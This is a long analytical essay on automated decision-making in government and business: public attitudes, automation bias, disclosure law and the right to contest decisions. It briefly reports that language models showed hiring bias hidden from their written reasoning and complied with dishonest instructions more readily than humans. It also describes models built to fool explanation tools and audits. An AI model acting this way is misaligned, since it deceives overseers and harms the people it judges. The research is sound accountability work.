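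Studies that raise the issue of unequal treatment directly have found more acceptance of machine decisions. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues found that the threat of inequality made people more favourable to algorithms making important medical decisions, an idea people usually dislike. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser, in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (2021), found that Black Americans viewed automated traffic enforcement more favourably when the police force had few Black officers.

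That preference is reasonable if the camera treats drivers alike and the officer doesn't. It is also the preference that a misleading claim of neutrality could most easily exploit. A person with good evidence that officials are biased may have no evidence about the software, and could end up preferring a system that learned from those officials' past decisions.

### Less outrage at a machine

An institution could also benefit from using a machine if people get less angry when a machine treats someone badly. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the first, 240 Americans read about a company that discriminated against women when it rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Some read that a human resources specialist had done the rating,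 others that an algorithm had. The story was based on a tool that Amazon had built and then scrapped.

Across the studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms can't be prejudiced. A company's reputation also improved less when an algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did. Technical knowledge didn't remove the effect. In a sample of more than 150 Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI were still less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination.

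Participants were more outraged when they read that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created the algorithm. An institution that says "the computer decided" leaves out this kind of information about the designers.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), co-written by one of the same researchers, reports a conflicting result. Across four studies, 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. This contradicts the explanation for the weaker outrage, and nobody has established why the results differ. News coverage of biased hiring tools may have changed what people expect of algorithms, but the descriptions participants read could matter just as much.

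### Who gets punished?

Participants who judge a fictional company have nothing at stake. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, tested the question in a laboratory, where decision-makers could face punishment after delegating a task that ended up harming someone. Those who had delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who had delegated to another person. Since both groups had delegated, delegation alone can't explain the difference, and using a machine must have given some extra protection.

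Following an algorithm's advice may not protect public officials from blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy, 2024) reports two experiments on three representative American samples. Respondents read about a judge who either followed or rejected an algorithm's advice and made a decision that turned out badly. In general, following the advice did not reduce the blame, and rejecting it did not increase it. Advice from an algorithm also had no more effect than advice from other sources. Respondents assigned more blame when they thought the judge was abdicating responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm.

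These findings would be consistent if a machine deflects blame when it replaces the human decision-maker, but much less when it advises an official whose name is on the decision. No single experiment has compared the two arrangements, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, the ICE supervisors who had to approve releases in their own names were correct to expect no protection from the software. They may still have been wrong to think the public would blame them more for rejecting its advice.

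A machine may also change how its user behaves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The researchers used a game in which people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they instead set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% chose full honesty.

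A person who turns a dial towards "profit" never has to tell the machine to lie. Similarly, a deployer's choice of target variable can produce a result that nobody would want to order openly. The analogy is imperfect, because players in a die game know that the extra money is dishonest, whereas an official who picks a target such as savings may sincerely believe in it. Human agents in the experiments also refused fully dishonest instructions much more often than AI models did. The companies have since replaced those models, so that comparison may be out of date, but the finding about vague goals concerns people's behaviour and doesn't depend on which model they used.

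### Officials who receive a score

In government, an official usually receives the software's score, and lawmakers often rely on that official to catch the software's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, would undermine this safeguard. Researchers have documented this bias mostly in aviation and healthcare, where staff use reliable automated equipment every day.

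Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow a prediction more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from human consultants. Participants acted as board members of a Dutch school who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores and half that consultants had. All were told that the predictions were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two kinds of evidence always conflicted.

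In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% of those who saw an algorithm's scores let the lowest-scoring teacher go, compared with 11.9% of those who saw consultants' scores. In the second, with 904 participants, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5% respectively. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, they were 4.8% and 8.6%. The algorithm carried no extra authority in any study, and the civil servants trusted it less than the consultants.

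These results are reassuring, but they address only part of the concern. Participants saw the contrary evidence in plain words right next to the score, but a caseworker with 60 files may see the score and never look for anything that contradicts it. Participants also decided only once, so they had no chance to develop the habit of trust that a pilot forms over years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves think it is too early to rule out automation bias in government.

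Other research suggests that trust in algorithms can be hard to reduce. Kennedy, Waggoner and Matthew Ward found in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (2022) that people had a lot of confidence in an algorithm's risk assessments compared with those of human experts, even when the researchers had told them that algorithms did no better than lay people at the task.

### Following the score when it fits a stereotype

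An official can also accept a score when it confirms a stereotype and override it when it doesn't, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. To test for this, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a typical Dutch name in some versions and the name El Amrani, common among people of Moroccan descent, in others. The table shows the share of participants of Dutch descent who let that teacher go.

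| Participants and source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, 12.3% of participants from the public let the teacher go when the name was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch. The researchers interpret this as selective adherence to both human and algorithmic advice. The evidence is thin. The difference passes the usual test of statistical significance only because the researchers had predicted its direction, and nearly all of it comes from the group that saw consultants' scores. The algorithm may have reduced the bias, but the study was too small to tell.

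The civil servants, by contrast, were more lenient when the teacher had a Moroccan name. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them more alert to discrimination. That seems likely, but the civil servants were also answering through a government-linked panel and may have wanted to look unprejudiced.

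Better support comes from studies in which people used risk scores to judge defendants. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that lay people relied on a score more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the same pattern in Stevenson's research on bail in Kentucky, but that example is weaker because Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar gains. In *Just Like I Thought* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found a related habit among Dutch police officers, who followed an AI system's recommendations mainly when these agreed with their own judgement.

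If officials use scores this way, even an impartial score can lead to unequal decisions. An official would treat two people with the same bad score differently by believing the score for one and doubting it for the other. The official could then cite the score as an impartial reason for the decision, and auditing the software would not reveal the unequal treatment.

### Testing the claim itself

Most of these experiments vary who or what decides. None compares the same automated decision with and without a statement that the system is impartial, so none measures the effect of a neutrality claim. A suitable experiment would have four groups read about the same refusal of a benefit. The figures here are hypothetical and give the share of readers who consider the refusal fair.

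| | No claim | Claim that the process is impartial |
|---|---|---|
| An official decides | 40% | 50% |
| A computer decides | 42% | 60% |

In this example, replacing the official with a computer raises acceptance by only 2 percentage points if the agency says nothing about neutrality. Claiming neutrality adds 10 points for the official and 18 for the computer, so the claim is more persuasive when it is about a machine. Researchers who tested only the first column would conclude that automation hardly matters. If the claim added 10 points in both rows, the agency would gain as much from calling the official neutral as from calling the computer neutral.

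There is limited evidence that claims of neutrality persuade people. People rely more on advice when they are told it comes from an algorithm, provided they are estimating or forecasting something and haven't seen the algorithm fail. But Lee found that automation made people more suspicious of decisions that seem to need human judgement, such as whom to hire, and these are the decisions institutions most need to defend. The evidence that people feel less outrage and punish less when a machine makes the decision is somewhat stronger. However, studies conflict on whether people think algorithms can be prejudiced, and the effect doesn't seem to extend to judges who take an algorithm's advice.

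Nearly all the participants were also ordinary members of the public, usually judging a stranger's case. Neutrality claims can have other audiences. The Army Corps of Engineers adopted its cost-benefit rules with powerful opponents in mind, and Workday's statements about its software now have to satisfy employers and a federal judge. A neutrality claim could fail to convince any rejected applicants and still persuade the people who decide whether the system stays in use.

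## What would organisations have to disclose?

An employer choosing hiring software, or a judge hearing a complaint about it, can't check a neutrality claim without knowing what people decided when they built and set up the system. The table lists eight of those decisions, the document that would reveal each one, and how much a reader could learn from the source code alone.

| Hidden choice | Document that would reveal it | What source code alone would show |
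|---|---|---|
| Purpose and target variable | A statement of the goal, the outcome the model predicts, and why one stands in for the other | Usually the target, but not the goal or the reasoning |
| Data source | A record of whose past cases the model learned from, and who recorded them | Perhaps a file name |
| Rejected alternatives | A memo on the other options, including using no software | Nothing |
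| Fairness measure | The chosen test and the reason for choosing it | The test, if the designer built it into the training |
| Threshold and its cost judgement | The cut-off, and how bad the deployer considers each kind of mistake | At most, the cut-off |
| Contract terms | The contract, including fees and the buyer's right to inspect | Nothing |
| Change log | A dated list of changes, with who approved them and why | The current version, unless earlier ones come with it |
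| Results by group | Counts of people scored, flagged and wrongly flagged in each group | Nothing |

If a system learns from data, its source code may not be enough to reproduce a score, because the numbers it learned are usually in a separate file. Code can still help experts find mistakes. But the code of the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have shown only that it predicted spending. They found the racial gap using patients' medical records.

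The other documents can matter just as much. A public change log would have shown at once that ICE's risk tool could no longer recommend release. A memo on rejected alternatives would show whether an agency had considered hiring more staff instead of buying software. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many American state leaders ask how to use AI without first asking whether to use it. Disclosure usually gives critics evidence they can use, although a legislature's openly stated partisan goal can now help protect its electoral map in federal court.

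### Notices, questionnaires and registers

Under Regulation B, an American lender that refuses a credit application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary lets the lender write "length of residence" without explaining how that counted against the applicant, and suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

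The lender also has some choice about which reasons to give. It may compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this hypothetical example, the two methods produce different reasons.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 12 | 20 | 22 |
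| Credit card balances | 15 | 21 | 30 |

The applicant falls short of people who just passed by 8 points on time in the job and 6 on card balances. Compared with everyone, the shortfall is 10 points on time in the job and 15 on card balances. A lender that gives only one reason could therefore truthfully give either. The notice is a limited form of an individual right to an explanation, and it leaves nearly all of the eight choices hidden.

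Since 2020, Canada's federal institutions have had to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for new systems that make or support administrative decisions, and publish the results. The answers produce a score, which puts the system at one of four impact levels. If the answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available marks, the institution can deduct 15% from the score. A system scoring 58% would drop to about 49%, which moves it from level III, where a person must make the final decision, to level II, where software may make it. Officials who want less human review therefore have a reason to describe their safeguards generously. Publication lets outsiders dispute the answers, but the questionnaire is mainly about plans and can't replace results from real use.

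The written requirements of the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard match the table even more closely. Its template has sections for the supplier, the data, the tool's performance and the alternatives the public body considered. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but by policy rather than law. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by January that year.

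American federal agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI systems. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, counts 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, write an impact assessment and continue monitoring them. Agencies don't have to publish the assessments. A reporter or lawyer can use the inventory to find out which systems to ask about, but it would probably not have revealed that two officials were pasting grant descriptions into ChatGPT.

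Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and that a significant change to a model trigger the same procedures as a change to the rule it applies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) similarly recommends public rulebooks, stable change logs and reasons that ordinary people can understand. Caputo's second proposal would be particularly useful against quiet changes such as ICE's, because the agency would have to defend the new version before using it.

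### The EU AI Act after the "digital omnibus"

The European Union's AI Act puts the most demanding disclosure duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare, education and policing. These duties were meant to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The dates in the table come from the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

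| Duty | What the organisation must describe | Who can read it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | What the system optimises for, design choices, data, accuracy for particular groups, later changes | Regulators | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Who is affected, likely harms, human oversight, complaints | Regulators, with a public summary from many public bodies | 2 December 2027 |
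| Registration | Purpose, inputs and basic logic | The public, except for police, migration and border systems | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

The registration date is an inference, because the omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk without expressly postponing the duty to register. There is little to register until those rules apply. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028.

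The technical documentation would reveal most of the eight choices, but only to regulators, because a rejected applicant or a journalist can't demand to see it. Smaller companies may also use a simplified form. The impact assessment is compulsory for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do one for its hiring software.

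A provider can decide that its system doesn't pose a significant risk, even if it is used in a high-risk field. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the European Commission wanted to stop requiring such providers to register, but lawmakers refused. However, they removed two items from the registration entry, including the short summary of why the provider considers itself exempt. The public will therefore see which exemption a company claims but not its reasoning, which critics would need in order to challenge the claim.

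Systems on sale before the start date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid the duties as long as it doesn't change the design significantly, which gives it a reason not to improve the tool.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which made compliance harder than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk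 systems are too demanding and that the omnibus only delayed them. For now, none of the three duties gives European job applicants any information to read.

### What companies disclose in practice

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must give selection rates by sex and race, so it covers the last row of the table of hidden choices. The law doesn't require the results to meet any standard.

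*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. The paper calls it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

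An employer can also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. A fine of up to $1,500 a day may be cheaper than a discrimination lawsuit. That could be one reason why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the level set by the four-fifths rule. Suppose 60 of 100 audited employers pass and 40 fail, but only 15 of those that pass and one of those that fail publish their results. About 94% of published audits would then show a pass, although only 60% of all the audited employers passed.

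In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found problems with the numbers. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and leaving them out can hide a failure. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. It also selects 100 of 400 people whose sex is unknown. If all 400 were women, the ratio would be 0.72. A reader of the audit can't rule that out, and some other splits would make the ratio even lower.

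For tools that give scores, the audits report how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could pass this test and still interview hardly any women. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which removed the public record of earlier results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the law leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

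The city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's checks. Across 32 companies, the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that the city also still had no complete inventory of its own AI tools.

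Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that New York City's law had led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly people now screen them. Illinois has gone further than New York City. Since January 2026, its employers have had to tell people about their use of AI in employment decisions and may not use it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

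Voluntary disclosure has similar gaps. A coalition of American state and local governments asks companies that sell AI to complete a form with 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Companies were best at describing what their product was for. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, for little or no relevant information. In one of these, the company wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results.

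The forms are public and searchable, and some companies told the researchers that they treated the forms as advertising. When asked about performance, one company gave the time its product saved on writing reports. Kuehnert and colleagues still see some value in the forms, because an official can ask about a vague answer before signing a contract. That works only if the official has the time and knowledge to ask, and can refuse to buy.

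### How a true explanation can mislead

A company can also publish an accurate but incomplete explanation that gives a false impression. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed how to do this systematically. They took unfair models whose workings were hidden and used a program to search for simple sets of rules that would match most of a model's decisions but appear much fairer. The program found such rules for models trained on real data about income and reoffending.

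Here is a hypothetical version. A lender uses a secret model but publishes a simple rule about income and missed payments to explain it.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Approved by the secret model | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) |
| Approved by the published rule | 280 (56%) | 250 (50%) |
| Applicants for whom the two agree | 480 (96%) | 420 (84%) |

The lender can truthfully say that its rule matches 90% of the model's decisions. Anyone who studies the rule will find a gap of 6 percentage points between the groups, but the model's real gap is 20. In group Y, the model refused 65 people who satisfied the published rule. The last row shows that the rule is misleading, because an honest summary shouldn't be much less accurate for one group. *Washing the Unwashable* (2022), by Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, presents a detection method based on this idea, but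 an auditor needs the model's actual decisions to use it.

Standard explanation software can also be fooled. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, change a person's details slightly, run the model again and record which changes affect the result. The altered cases often don't look like real people, so a model can be built to detect them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that gave harmless answers to these test cases while discriminating in real ones.

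*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), by Jade Garcia Bourrée, Augustin Godinot and colleagues, considers a company that changes its answers only when a regulator audits it. A regulator that relies on a public data set is easy to fool, because the company can work out which answers will look right, so the regulator needs information the company doesn't have. Gerchick and colleagues also mention "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that produces the most flattering figures.

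In 2025, Karvonen and Marks tested language models on hiring decisions and found bias that didn't show up in the reasoning the models wrote out before deciding. An employer could publish such reasoning in good faith and still mislead its readers.

These experiments show that misleading explanations are fairly easy to produce, but not how often companies produce them. They are a good reason to prefer records of real decisions to explanations written afterwards.

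### Secrets, gaming, cost and unread documents

Companies often say that disclosure would give away trade secrets. This objection has some force for source code and a model's learned weights, which a rival could copy, but much less for the other items in the table. A competitor gains little from learning that a hospital's software predicts spending, or that it refers 18% of one group and 27% of another. If a document contains trade secrets, an auditor or a court can examine it in confidence.

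English courts have already dealt with this objection in disputes with public bodies, and Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe three of them. In *Eisai* (2008), the body that decides which medicines the National Health Service should fund had refused to give a drug company a fully working version of its cost-effectiveness model. The company challenged the refusal, and the Court of Appeal ruled it unfair, rejecting the body's arguments about confidentiality and cost. The user of a working model can change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds, which nobody can do with a printed description.

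In *Savva* (2010), the same court required a London council to explain the formula behind its personal care budgets. The court accepted that giving reasons would take some effort, but said it was "what simple fairness requires". In *Ames* (2018), the Legal Aid Agency, which pays for criminal defence, refused to disclose the calculator it had used to set a lawyer's fees. The High Court called the refusal "untenable" and held that the fee offer was invalid.

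These rulings show that courts can overturn a public body's decision because of secrecy. But they concerned fairly simple calculators and models, and someone had to go to court each time. They also rest on duties that apply to public authorities, so they don't help someone whom a private lender has refused.

The strength of the gaming objection, that people will cheat once they know the rules, depends on what the organisation discloses. If a tax office announces that it checks every deduction above €5,000, it will receive many claims for €4,999. A lender that tells people to pay their bills on time has much less to fear, because anyone who follows the advice becomes a safer borrower. Publishing the purpose, the data source or the results by group gives a cheat almost no help. Fraud investigators therefore have a good case for keeping some thresholds and inputs confidential, but not for keeping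 everything secret.

Cost is a fair concern for small organisations. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act's rules on certain high-risk systems costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Disclosure is only part of that cost. The total comes to about €2 to €4 per applicant for a system that handles 10,000 applicants, but about €240 to €400 per applicant for one that handles 100, which could make a useful tool too expensive. The simplified form for smaller companies is a sensible response, provided it still requires results by group.

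The last objection is that nobody reads these documents. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure mostly fails because people ignore it or can't understand it. New York's experience supports their argument for applicants, since the students often struggled to find the notices and audits. But a few expert readers can be enough, as they were for Ofqual's report on its 2020 exam formula. Regulators should therefore ask for a short public summary and a full technical file, and give researchers, journalists and lawyers access to the file.

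## What would people need in order to challenge an automated decision?

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person or group to challenge an automated decision and have it changed. People who have been refused need this ability even if experts find a fault in the system's documents, because finding a fault does not by itself change a decision.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how hard it can be to challenge an automated decision. The grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults who can't support themselves, and about 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Under rules introduced in April 2022, people can apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks government databases for each applicant and asks the bank how much money the applicant received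 that month. It refuses anyone who received more than R624.

Suppose Nomsa, who has no job, receives R800 from her brother to pass on to their mother. The bank check counts the money as income, and SASSA refuses her the grant. Nomsa could challenge that result by showing where the money went. She could also challenge the system, because a check that counts every deposit as income will make the same mistake about other people.

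In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that American proposals concentrate on governing whole systems in advance, and that people also need a right to challenge individual results. They classify such rights by whether the law sets precise rules or a vague standard that someone must interpret later, and by whether it regulates only the procedure or also defines what counts as a wrong decision. Precise rules help people like Nomsa, who are unlikely to have a lawyer to argue about what a standard means.

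### Learning that a system was used

Nomsa applied online, so she can guess that a computer was involved. People whom a system selects for investigation may never find out that it selected them. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud, and the government used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Officials didn't have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and they kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters couldn't adapt to it.

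Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but SyRI's secrecy meant nobody could check whether the intrusion was justified or whether the model discriminated. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. The court never found that SyRI had treated anyone unequally, so the case shows that a court can rule against a system because of its secrecy alone.

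Publishing documents doesn't necessarily help applicants. Canada has published an impact assessment and an outside review of the system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit and found three mismatches:

- The documents describe the system as transparent, but applicants try to work out its logic by comparing their results with other people's.
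- The documents describe one uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences depend on their nationality and where they apply from.
- The assessment doesn't adequately count waiting as a harm, although long uncertainty disrupts applicants' lives.

Applicants may not know which tool to complain about. Canadian visa officers also use Chinook, a tool that condenses applications into short summaries. Immigration lawyers blame it for generic refusals, while the immigration department says it is based on Microsoft Excel and makes no decisions. The confusion among Reddit users shows that an official can complete an impact assessment without giving a refused applicant anything to use in a challenge. Reddit users aren't a representative sample of applicants, however, and their confusion isn't evidence that the triage system makes mistakes.

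### Getting reasons

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known right to reasons. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

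An organisation could avoid these duties by arguing that someone else made the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a German who was refused credit because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The National Law Review reports that the agency denied making any decision, because lenders decide independently how to use its scores. But lenders usually can't explain a score they bought, so on SCHUFA's argument nobody would have had to explain it.

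The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore could not escape Article 22 by leaving the final decision to a bank. The case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring, so the applicant didn't win outright (Michalsons). People could also still dispute whether a lender draws "strongly" on a score when it combines the score with other evidence.

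The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the case, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight and claimed that further details were a trade secret. The score it disclosed suggested that CK's credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

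An expert appointed by the Austrian court said that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. She would also need a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, to check whether the company had used the method it described.

The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be. Nomsa, for example, could act immediately on an explanation such as "SASSA counted R800 received on 3 May as income. Without it, you would have qualified."

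A company that considers information about how its credit scores work a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). This is a good compromise, because the company can no longer decide for itself that secrecy comes first. However, CK applied for enforcement after an Austrian judgment of 2019, and few people would spend more than five years fighting over a phone contract.

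### Checking the data and the calculation

A clear explanation can still be false. In two American cases about secret commercial software, the courts reached different conclusions on whether people must be able to check their scores.

Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis*, pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk tool used by American courts, rated him as high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose method was secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. The court required future reports to include a warning to judges about the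 tool's secrecy and limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Checking the inputs could have revealed an extra conviction recorded by mistake, but not a formula that gave too much weight to a correct answer. Judges learn from the warnings that they should be careful, but not how far wrong a score might be. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), written by a member of New York's Legal Aid Society, says that defendants were regularly denied, on trade-secret grounds, information they could have used to cross-examine computer-derived evidence.

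Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and tried to remove teachers with low ratings. Neither the teachers nor the district could see the full calculation, and the union's expert could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but let them go to trial on due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something important. The judge said that SAS could keep its method secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores for such serious decisions.

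The district settled before trial, so no court finally decided whether it had violated the Constitution. In the settlement, it agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores they couldn't verify. The two cases also differ in how much the score mattered, since Loomis's judge cited other reasons for the sentence. But the Houston judge's approach to secrecy is better. A public body chooses its supplier, so a person who had no part in that choice shouldn't suffer because the contract forbids checking.

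### Reaching someone who can reverse the decision

Nomsa could appeal to a tribunal, but the regulations barred applicants from submitting evidence they hadn't given SASSA with the application. The online form had no place to upload extra information. The tribunal would therefore see the same R800 and could not consider a letter from Nomsa's brother. The government conceded in court that this kind of appeal was too narrow.

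Many laws rely on a human reviewer to catch mistakes like this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect, partly because of automation bias. The promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, and an agency can blame the reviewer when the system fails. Green proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and letting the public examine the evidence.

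The argument is persuasive about officials who glance at a score while making the original decision, but weaker about appeals, because an appeal reviewer can hear facts that the system never had. Nomsa's reviewer wouldn't need statistics to see that money for her mother isn't her income. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, similarly argue that without human review the checks miss the context of informal livelihoods. *Challenging the Machine*, a Lawfare article about a report by Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), recommends letting people raise relevant factors that a system left out.

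Human review is worth keeping for individual mistakes, provided the reviewer can accept new evidence, can reverse the decision and has enough time. A reviewer who must close 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Even a good reviewer can't make an unsuitable rule acceptable, because most of the people it harms will never appeal.

### Stopping the harm while waiting

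A person who wins back a payment on appeal after six months has still had to live without the money for that time. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which Kaminski and Urban study, deals with this problem unusually well. A cardholder who disputes a charge in time can withhold payment of that amount while the card company investigates. The company can't report the amount as overdue in the meantime, and it must finish within 90 days. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision but sets no such deadline and doesn't suspend the decision.

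The equivalent for Nomsa would be temporary payments while she waits for a decision on her appeal. This would encourage some hopeless appeals, but SASSA could limit the payments to a few months and to people who give a specific reason why the data are wrong.

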